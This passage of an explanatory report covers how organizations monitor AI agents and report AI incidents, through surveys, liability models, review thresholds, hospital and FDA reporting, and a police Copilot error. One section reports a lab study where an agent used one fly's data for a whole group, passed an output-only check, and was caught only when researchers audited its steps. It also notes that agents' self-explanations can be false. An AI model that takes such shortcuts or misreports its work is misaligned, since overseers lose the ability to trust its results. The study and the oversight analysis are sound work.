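An organization falls outside the 6 percent if it lacks any one of the three capabilities, so many of the others still have some controls. For example, 52 percent of organizations oversee most of their agents in real time. Almost all respondents (99 percent) had seen at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that required somebody to step in. But the survey didn't measure severity, so these incidents could range from a badly worded email to a lost payment.

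Among organizations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77 percent of those with full coverage said they had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62 percent of the others. The true gap could be larger, because organizations that monitor less will miss more of the errors that got through. But organizations with full coverage may also have more money or simpler agents, which could also explain the gap. Only about 105 respondents had full coverage, and they were judging their own controls. EY advises companies on AI, so it benefits if they decide they need more controls. As EconoTimes notes, the survey shows an association and can't establish that the controls caused better results.

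### Checking how an agent did its work

An agent can reach the right answer in a way that will fail next time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly's data for the whole group.

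That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they checked how the agent had reached the answer. A reviewer who graded only the final outputs would have counted this run as correct, although the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with different flies. An organization that monitors agents should examine the steps in at least some of the runs it samples.

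Passi and Singh distinguish three ways to oversee an agent. In auditing, people review the work after the agent has finished. In real-time monitoring, they watch the work as it happens and can interrupt it. In steering, they guide the agent beforehand by limiting which files it can open, setting a budget, requiring approval for certain actions or explaining how to do the task.

Auditing can take more time than the task justifies. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five agents had to find which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read. Asking the agents to explain themselves is quicker, but their explanations can be incomplete or false.

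People monitoring an agent in real time have even less time to read. Passi and Singh recommend showing them a few signs of trouble instead of everything the agent does. Ryo, the lead researcher on the laboratory's project, used a simple graph to check whether an analysis of a fly's leg movements made sense. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the graph don't alternate, something has already gone wrong.

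The graph doesn't catch every problem. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between these programming languages can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. An office can build checks for such failures, such as an alert when an agent marks 200 messages as answered but sends only 150 replies. However, it has to anticipate each failure.

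Steering can rule out some failures, since an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them. It also demands a lot from users, who have to anticipate what might go wrong. Passi and Singh advise deploying organizations to give overseers enough time, training and authority, and to secure access to the provider's records when something fails. Without these, the overseer is mainly there to take the blame.

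These recommendations are based on laboratory tests in which researchers closely observed agents working on tasks the researchers had designed. The cases show that such failures happen and are hard to see, but not how often they happen in an office. Passi and Singh also didn't measure whether organizations that follow their advice have fewer failures.

### How liability changes the reason to monitor

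An organization has less reason to look for errors if somebody else pays for them. Take the earlier office, where a review costs \$6, catches 70 percent of errors and prevents \$400 of harm each time it catches one. Suppose \$380 of that harm falls on a client and the other \$20 is damage to the office's own reputation. If the office has to compensate the client, review pays at any error rate above 2.1 percent. If the provider has to pay instead, the break-even rate is

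$$\frac{6}{0.7 \times 20} \approx 43\%.$$

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model this problem formally. A professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, decides whether to use an AI system and whether to make the effort to check its advice. The developer decides how much to invest in accuracy, and the professional can't observe that investment. If the professional is liable for harm, they have the right incentive to check, but the developer has no reason to improve the system. If the developer is liable instead, it invests more, but the professional checks less.

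De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the professional liable is better only when checking is essential. Once the technology is accurate enough to use without checking, making the developer liable can make it more accurate still, so the best rule may change as AI improves. In their model, better technology can backfire by leading professionals to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. Improving professionals' ability to check can also backfire, because the developer may respond by making its system less accurate than it should be.

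A third rule makes the developer liable only if the professional checked the output. This keeps some pressure on both, but a court must be able to establish whether the professional did so, and a click on "approve" would be poor evidence of that.

In the model, professionals judge the risks of using AI correctly, so it leaves out over-trust. Liability probably has less effect on an overconfident organization. An office that wrongly believes its error rate is below the break-even point will skip review even if it is liable for all the harm. A lawsuit might eventually correct the belief, but random checks would correct it sooner and more cheaply.

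Liability often falls on the deploying organization, as it did on Air Canada after its chatbot misled a customer. Some providers accept part of it. De Chiara and colleagues mention Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over material its AI generated. In their model, a promise like this encourages customers to adopt the product and gives Microsoft a stronger reason to prevent infringement, but it would also give customers less reason to check for infringement themselves.

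### When to loosen oversight and when to tighten it

If an organization writes its rules for changing oversight before it sees the results, it is less likely to explain away bad news or overreact to one bad week. These rules could suit the office in the earlier example, where full review is worthwhile at error rates above 2.1 percent.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| 4 or more errors in a weekly sample of 100 | Grade 300 more outputs within days, and restore full review if 6 or more contain errors |
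| One severe error | Require approval for that kind of action until staff know the cause |
| New model version, or a large change in the cases | Return to the level of review used at launch until a new sample is ready |
| At most 13 errors in 1,000 outputs over ten weeks, none severe | Stop reviewing routine cases, but keep the weekly sample |

The second sample in the first row separates real rises from false alarms. If the error rate has risen to 3 percent, 300 outputs will contain 6 or more errors about 89 percent of the time. If it is still 1 percent, this happens about 8 percent of the time.

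Loosening review requires more evidence than tightening it because a wrong decision to drop review can be expensive and slow to reverse. If the office finds 13 or fewer errors in 1,000 outputs, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below the break-even point. A system with a true error rate of 1 percent would pass this test about 87 percent of the time. Grading the sample costs \$20,000, and dropping full review then saves \$32,000 a month.

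The office should decide on the ten weeks in advance. If it checks the results every week and stops as soon as they seem good enough, a mediocre system is more likely to pass by chance. Graders also need to see the AI's original outputs, since the corrected versions would mostly reflect the reviewers' skill.

A thousand good outputs can't rule out a disaster that happens once in 10,000 cases. The office might therefore let an agent answer routine questions without review but still require approval for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting records or sending large payments. The office can also loosen review for one type of case at a time.

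Good monitoring can replace some prior approval, because the office will discover mistakes quickly and can reverse them. Leaders in the EY survey seem to share this view. According to EconoTimes, 54 percent of those with full coverage were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33 percent of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46 and 24 percent. But leaders who were already enthusiastic about agents may also have invested more in controls.

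Other companies' confidence in AI is weak evidence for changing an organization's own rules. Plumb reported that the share of companies in VentureBeat's surveys that allowed unreviewed production changes, or planned to, fell from 75 to 56 percent in a month. But an organization that has recently sampled its own system's output knows more about that system than those companies do.

Unnecessary review can continue for years because nothing alerts the office when a system improves. The office can avoid this by testing whether it can loosen review or needs to tighten it each time the provider releases a new version.

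## Recognizing and reporting incidents

An office that grades 100 random outputs a week would need about two years to find an error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. The office will usually learn about such an error only if somebody runs into it and reports it. A report can also include what happened and who was affected, which an error count doesn't show.

### How 200 errors become 6 reports

An error is reported only if a staff member notices it, connects it with the AI system, considers it serious enough to report, knows where to report it and feels safe doing so. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for public databases of AI incidents. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the funnel might work in one organization whose system produces 10,000 outputs a month.

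| Step | Errors left | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes an error | 200 | |
| Somebody notices it | 100 | 50% |
| They attribute it to the AI | 30 | 30% |
| They think it is serious enough to report | 15 | 50% |
| They know where to report it | 10 | 67% |
| They feel safe and report it | 6 | 60% |

Managers who count only reported errors see an error rate of 0.06 percent, while the true rate is 2 percent. If each error costs \$400, they see \$2,400 of damage a month instead of \$80,000. Their confidence in the system looks justified to them, so they may cut the monitoring that could have revealed the unreported errors.

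The number of reports can also fall without any improvement in the system, or rise despite one. If staff come to trust the system more and attribute only 15 of the 100 noticed errors to it, reports fall from 6 to 3. If an update halves the number of errors and a simpler form triples the share that staff report, reports rise from 6 to 9.

Grading a random sample of outputs can show how many errors go unreported. A sample of 300 should contain about 6 errors, as many as staff reported from all 10,000 outputs. That result would imply a monthly total of roughly 90 to 430 errors, so staff would be reporting between 1 and 7 percent of them.

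### Where belief affects reporting

People who trust a system check it less, so they notice fewer errors. Trust may also affect what they blame when something goes wrong. Suppose the sepsis model gives a patient a low score and the patient then deteriorates. The nurse could blame the model, a late blood test or their own failure to check on the patient sooner. If the model has done well for a year, the late blood test will seem the more likely cause, and that may be correct.

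*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* draws on the psychologist Weiner's theory that people expect a failure to recur if they think its cause is stable, but not if they think it is temporary. A nurse who blames the low score on one late blood test has little reason to report it. But if the model scores patients too low whenever a test is late, other patients are at risk too.

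Distrust can also lead people to leave errors unreported. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of physicians who find a triage tool unhelpful and ignore it. They don't report a malfunction, so the manufacturer never learns that its tool is failing.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of belief on reporting. One of the closest, *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (Popa, Gîndac and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 109 people in a Romanian health care network. Respondents more inclined to protect themselves legally were somewhat less confident that they could explain, document and report an AI error (a correlation of −0.27). Those who knew more about the liability rules were more confident (0.49, or 0.41 after adjusting for profession). People who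 had witnessed an AI error or near miss were more confident and also more inclined to protect themselves legally.

Of the three groups of survey respondents, the one with the most trust in AI was also the most confident about reporting its errors, so the survey doesn't suggest that trust discourages people from reporting errors. However, the trust questions also covered trust in the institution, which could explain the result. The survey measured how people felt about reporting rather than whether they reported anything, and it can't show whether trust or confidence came first.

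There also seems to be no good survey of workers who hide AI errors or quietly fix them. Quiet fixing is probably common, because a physician who corrects an AI-written note has already solved the immediate problem. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at MedStar Health, said MedStar's evaluations of AI scribes found several errors in each patient visit (Healthcare Innovation, *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, 2026). Nobody could file a report for every one, so a hospital could count corrections from the edits physicians make and ask for reports only when an error reached a patient or could have caused serious harm.

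### What hospital staff report

Hospital staff left most errors unreported long before hospitals used AI. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review of research on patient safety, cites an estimate that staff report fewer than 10 percent of errors.

In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, Taylor (2025) searched Pennsylvania's database of patient safety reports for events involving AI. Very few reports described AI as a cause. In most of the sample, staff had used AI to detect or prevent a problem, and it had sometimes found something on a scan that a person had missed. The exceptions included misread images and a new monitoring program that sent so many notifications that staff reportedly took longer to spot an urgent finding.

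These results could mean that AI rarely harms patients, but staff may also leave AI out of their reports. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), which did the analysis, notes that staff may not know that a device uses AI, and that a bad recommendation may not be noticed until much later. It asks staff to write "AI" in the report and name the product. The sample was too limited to show how often AI contributes to harm.

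MedStar staff can flag in safety reports that AI may have been involved in an incident. Ratwani called this "a weak solution" because staff may blame something else. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a similar flag. It has also opened an inbox for problems that don't affect safety and is bringing in clinical reviewers who understand AI.

A hospital's record software could attach a list of the AI tools used in a patient's care to every safety report, so that the hospital wouldn't have to rely on staff to identify the AI. Reviewers could then look for patterns. In the invented example, if all 100 noticed errors got past the attribution step and the later steps stayed the same, there would be 20 reports instead of 6. Reviewers would need more time, though, because many of the listed tools would be unrelated to the event.

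A single report can reveal a failure that everyone else has missed. The Patient Safety Authority describes a nurse who reported at about 10 p.m. that a pager had stopped receiving alarms from patients' heart monitors. The fault affected the whole hospital, but the other units hadn't noticed, so a manager would have been wrong to take their silence as proof that their alerts worked. Engineers fixed the fault by 12:30 a.m. The pagers weren't an AI system, but sepsis alerts could also fail without most units noticing.

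### Reports in the US medical device database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices. Babic and colleagues linked 943 of these reports, filed from 2010 to 2023, to 823 devices that use AI, an average of just over one report per device in 14 years. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63 percent of the reports. They also state that more than 98 percent came from fewer than five devices, but this seems inconsistent with their breakdown by product type, in which the top four types account for 82 percent.

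The number of reports is a poor guide to how dangerous a device is. A manufacturer with many reports may be more diligent about filing them, and the database doesn't show how often people use each device. One patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, but both said it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Many reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and 73 percent didn't indicate whether a health professional had reported it, compared with 43 percent of reports on medical devices in general. A hospital reading such a report can't tell whether the failure happened in a setting like its own.

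Some reports attribute the problem to user error, often with good reason. One person had used an expired test strip in a glucose monitor. A heart test by the company HeartFlow wrongly gave a patient a negative result, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow investigated and concluded that an analyst, not the software, was at fault. That may be correct, but the company was judging its own product. If many users make the same mistake, the design may be part of the problem.

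Other failures are visible only across many cases. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The device greatly overestimates the risk, but no single result is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80 percent chance of having the disease may still be healthy. Staff could report every clear malfunction and still miss this problem, which a hospital can find only by comparing many predictions with what happened.

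These gaps matter more as hospitals use more AI. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorized over 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025. Its review of 22 studies also found that hospitals and regulators make too little use of continuous surveillance.

### What executives and public databases miss

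In IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 80 percent of executives said that an AI incident had reached their board or top management in the past year. Of those organizations, 40 percent changed their AI policy in response. The survey covered 3,221 executives at organizations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (Nordqvist, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, 2026). In BSI's *Human by Design* (2026), 75 percent of organizations had an AI failure in the past year, while 38 percent had a program for governing AI.

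IBM and BSI both sell services for managing AI, so they benefit if organizations worry about AI failures. The executives in IBM's survey could count only the incidents they heard about, so the survey can't show how many errors never reached them. An organization that didn't change its policy may have ignored a warning, or it may have found that the policy worked.

Responsibility for failures is often unclear. In IBM's survey, 98 percent of executives said their organization had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when asked who is responsible for harmful outcomes from AI agents, only 17 percent gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. If executives don't agree on who is responsible, employees who find an error probably won't know whom to tell.

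Public databases of AI incidents depend mostly on news coverage. When Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026, the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor listed 9,218. The OECD's monitor can count one event several times if newspapers return to it after more than four days. But both databases miss most of the harm that AI does, especially harm that is gradual or hard to trace. For example, a credit model that penalizes people in certain postcodes might never make the news.

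*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, warns that incident databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A buyer who finds no incidents listed for a product has therefore learned little about its reliability, especially if the product has few users.

### Who has to report, and to whom

Most laws on AI incidents cover only certain systems or companies.

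| Law | Who has to report | What they have to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of laws protecting fundamental rights |
| US medical device rules | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries; manufacturers also report malfunctions that could cause them |
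| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced AI models | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of the most advanced AI models | The same as in California |

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deploying organization that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider first and then the authorities. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that reports to the authorities are due within 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The definition of a serious incident excludes near misses, so a hospital that caught a dangerous dose in time would have no duty to report it under this rule, even though another hospital might not catch the same error.

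These duties will not take effect until December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In IBM's survey, 41 percent of executives in the EU said they were speeding up their investment in AI governance ahead of the 2027 date.

Under Part 803 of the FDA's regulations, a US hospital must report a death involving a medical device to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. It must also tell the manufacturer about a serious injury within the same period. The rules cover only medical devices, so they usually wouldn't apply to a billing tool or a chatbot that books appointments.

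California's and New York's incident-reporting laws apply to developers, so a city or company that only uses a chatbot has no duty to report under either law. In California, developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI incident reporting as of May 2026, and they note that neither state requires the reports to be public. Customers may therefore never hear about an incident that a developer reported.

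A legal duty to report AI incidents also doesn't help if nobody recognizes that AI contributed to the harm. A hospital that blames an injury on a late blood test won't report it as an AI incident, even if the law sets a strict deadline.

### How West Midlands Police disclosed a Copilot error

In late 2025, West Midlands Police, a British force, told Parliament that it had not used AI, and then discovered that it had. *Deny, deny, admit* (Anderson, 2026) recounts how a safety group in Birmingham met that October to decide whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match against Aston Villa. The police had given the group a report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham, which had never taken place and was an error by Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

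| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | The safety group meets to consider the match |
| October 31 | The home secretary orders an inspection of how police forces advise such groups |
| November 6 | Aston Villa and Maccabi play without Maccabi's fans |
| December 1 and January 6 | A parliamentary committee takes evidence on the case |
| January 9, 2026 | The chief constable, Craig Guildford, learns that Copilot produced the error |
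| January 12 | Guildford tells the committee and apologizes |

The inspection date comes from a letter by the chief inspector of constabulary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), and the hearing dates come from Commsrisk. *UK police blame Microsoft Copilot for intelligence mistake* (Warren, 2026) quotes Guildford as writing that he had learned of Copilot's role "on Friday afternoon", which was apparently January 9, based on the article's date.

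The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) reports that Guildford had earlier told MPs that the force did not use AI and that one person had made the mistake. Radio Royal's *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* reports that the committee had also heard that the false match came from a Google search. The force therefore knew that the match was false but attributed it to the wrong source. It corrected the attribution six weeks after the first hearing and about three months after the safety group met.

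If Guildford's account is accurate, he was mistaken about whether the force used AI at all, rather than about how reliable Copilot was. A chief who thinks nobody uses AI has no reason to ask whether it caused an error. Asking the person who wrote the passage which tools they used, and checking Copilot's logs, might have settled the question before the first hearing. But the public accounts don't show who knew about Copilot earlier or why they didn't say so.

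Copilot's effect on the ban is also uncertain. The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes the ban to the false information. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* describes Copilot as partly informing the decision. Critics accused the force of exaggerating the threat from the fans, so the ban might have gone ahead without the invented match. The force suspended its use of Copilot, according to the OECD's summary.

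### What providers and customers tell each other

A provider can see failures across many customers, while each customer sees only its own. Suppose 40 cities use the same chatbot, and it gives 5,000 answers a month in each city. Once in 50,000 answers, it wrongly tells someone facing eviction that they have no right to appeal. Each city can expect this error once every ten months, but the provider can expect it four times a month across all the cities.

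If staff report 3 percent of these errors, as in the invented funnel, one city would wait almost 28 years on average for its first report. If all the cities passed their reports on, the provider would receive a report about every eight months. It could then tell every city which question triggers the error, and each city could search its logs for other residents who got the same answer. Without that notice, the cities would probably look for more familiar problems, such as wrong opening hours.

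As with disclaimers, a specific notice should help more than a general warning, but no study seems to have measured whether providers' incident notices change what customers look for. The notices could also narrow customers' attention. If a provider reports only incidents in which its AI invented facts, customers may stop looking for omissions.

Providers often don't share what they know about incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect detailed incident data but have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Customers may make providers more reluctant to share if they treat every disclosure as a reason to buy from someone else. A provider that reports ten failures may have a worse product than one that reports none, or it may have searched for failures more thoroughly.

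Providers also need information from customers, because their automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The maker of the glucose monitor in the FDA's database tried to investigate some complaints but couldn't get enough information from users.

Popa and colleagues suggest that a useful report should include the situation, the input, the system's version and output, what the clinician did, what happened to the patient, and what the hospital told the patient or the provider. The version is easy to overlook, but without it the provider may test a newer model and conclude that the problem doesn't exist. Much of this information could come from logs if the contract gives the customer access to them. The report should leave out personal details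 that the provider doesn't need.

Many organizations have no regular way to hear about a provider's failures. In IBM's survey, only 21 percent of executives said their organization continuously monitored the risks of AI from other companies. An organization can start by naming one person to receive providers' notices, pass on staff reports and check whether anyone acted on them.

### Liability and the value of shared reports

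A written report can become evidence in a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer may advise against writing one. Uncertainty about who is liable adds to this caution. In an IBM survey of executives, 20 percent thought providers and deployers should share liability for serious harm proportionally, 14 percent thought the provider should be liable, and 19 percent thought the issue called for new regulation. For *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulizio, Dua and colleagues held focus groups with 19 people at a large medical center in Texas. The participants disagreed about whether clinicians should take full responsibility for errors that result from AI.

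Contracts often make the customer liable rather than the provider. Ratwani said that companies selling patient-record software typically have a clause that protects them from liability and leaves the hospital responsible, and he sees the same happening with AI. Such a clause affects how much each side monitors. It also means that a hospital takes most of the legal risk when it reports a failure, while the provider and its other customers get much of the benefit.

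Suppose a hospital finds a fault in an AI tool that 40 other hospitals also use. Reporting the fault costs \$20,000 in staff time and expected legal expenses. The hospital saves \$5,000 because the provider fixes the fault sooner, and each of the others saves \$2,000. Together the hospitals gain \$65,000 after the cost of reporting, but the one that reports loses \$15,000. It could reasonably decide not to report the fault even if it knew exactly how unreliable the tool was.

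Legal protection for reports would make reporting less risky, but it could also make it harder for an injured patient to find out what went wrong. One compromise is to protect the hospital's analysis while giving the patient the facts and the original records. Hospitals can already be open about harm without accepting blame in some cases. Under Canadian guidelines, staff should explain harmful events to patients, and hospitals may repay some of a patient's expenses without admitting liability, according to *Adverse event reporting in healthcare*. These guidelines cover medical harm in general, so they don't show that the same approach would produce more reports about AI.

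Staying silent about a failure is also risky, because it may come out anyway. West Midlands Police had to apologize for giving Parliament incorrect evidence as well as for the original error.

Near misses are probably the easiest incidents to share. When a pharmacist stops a wrong dose, no patient is hurt, so there is little to sue over, but other hospitals can learn almost as much as they would from an injury. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting near misses involving AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely. Hospitals that use the same product could start such a system with a shared form and an agreement to leave out patients' names.
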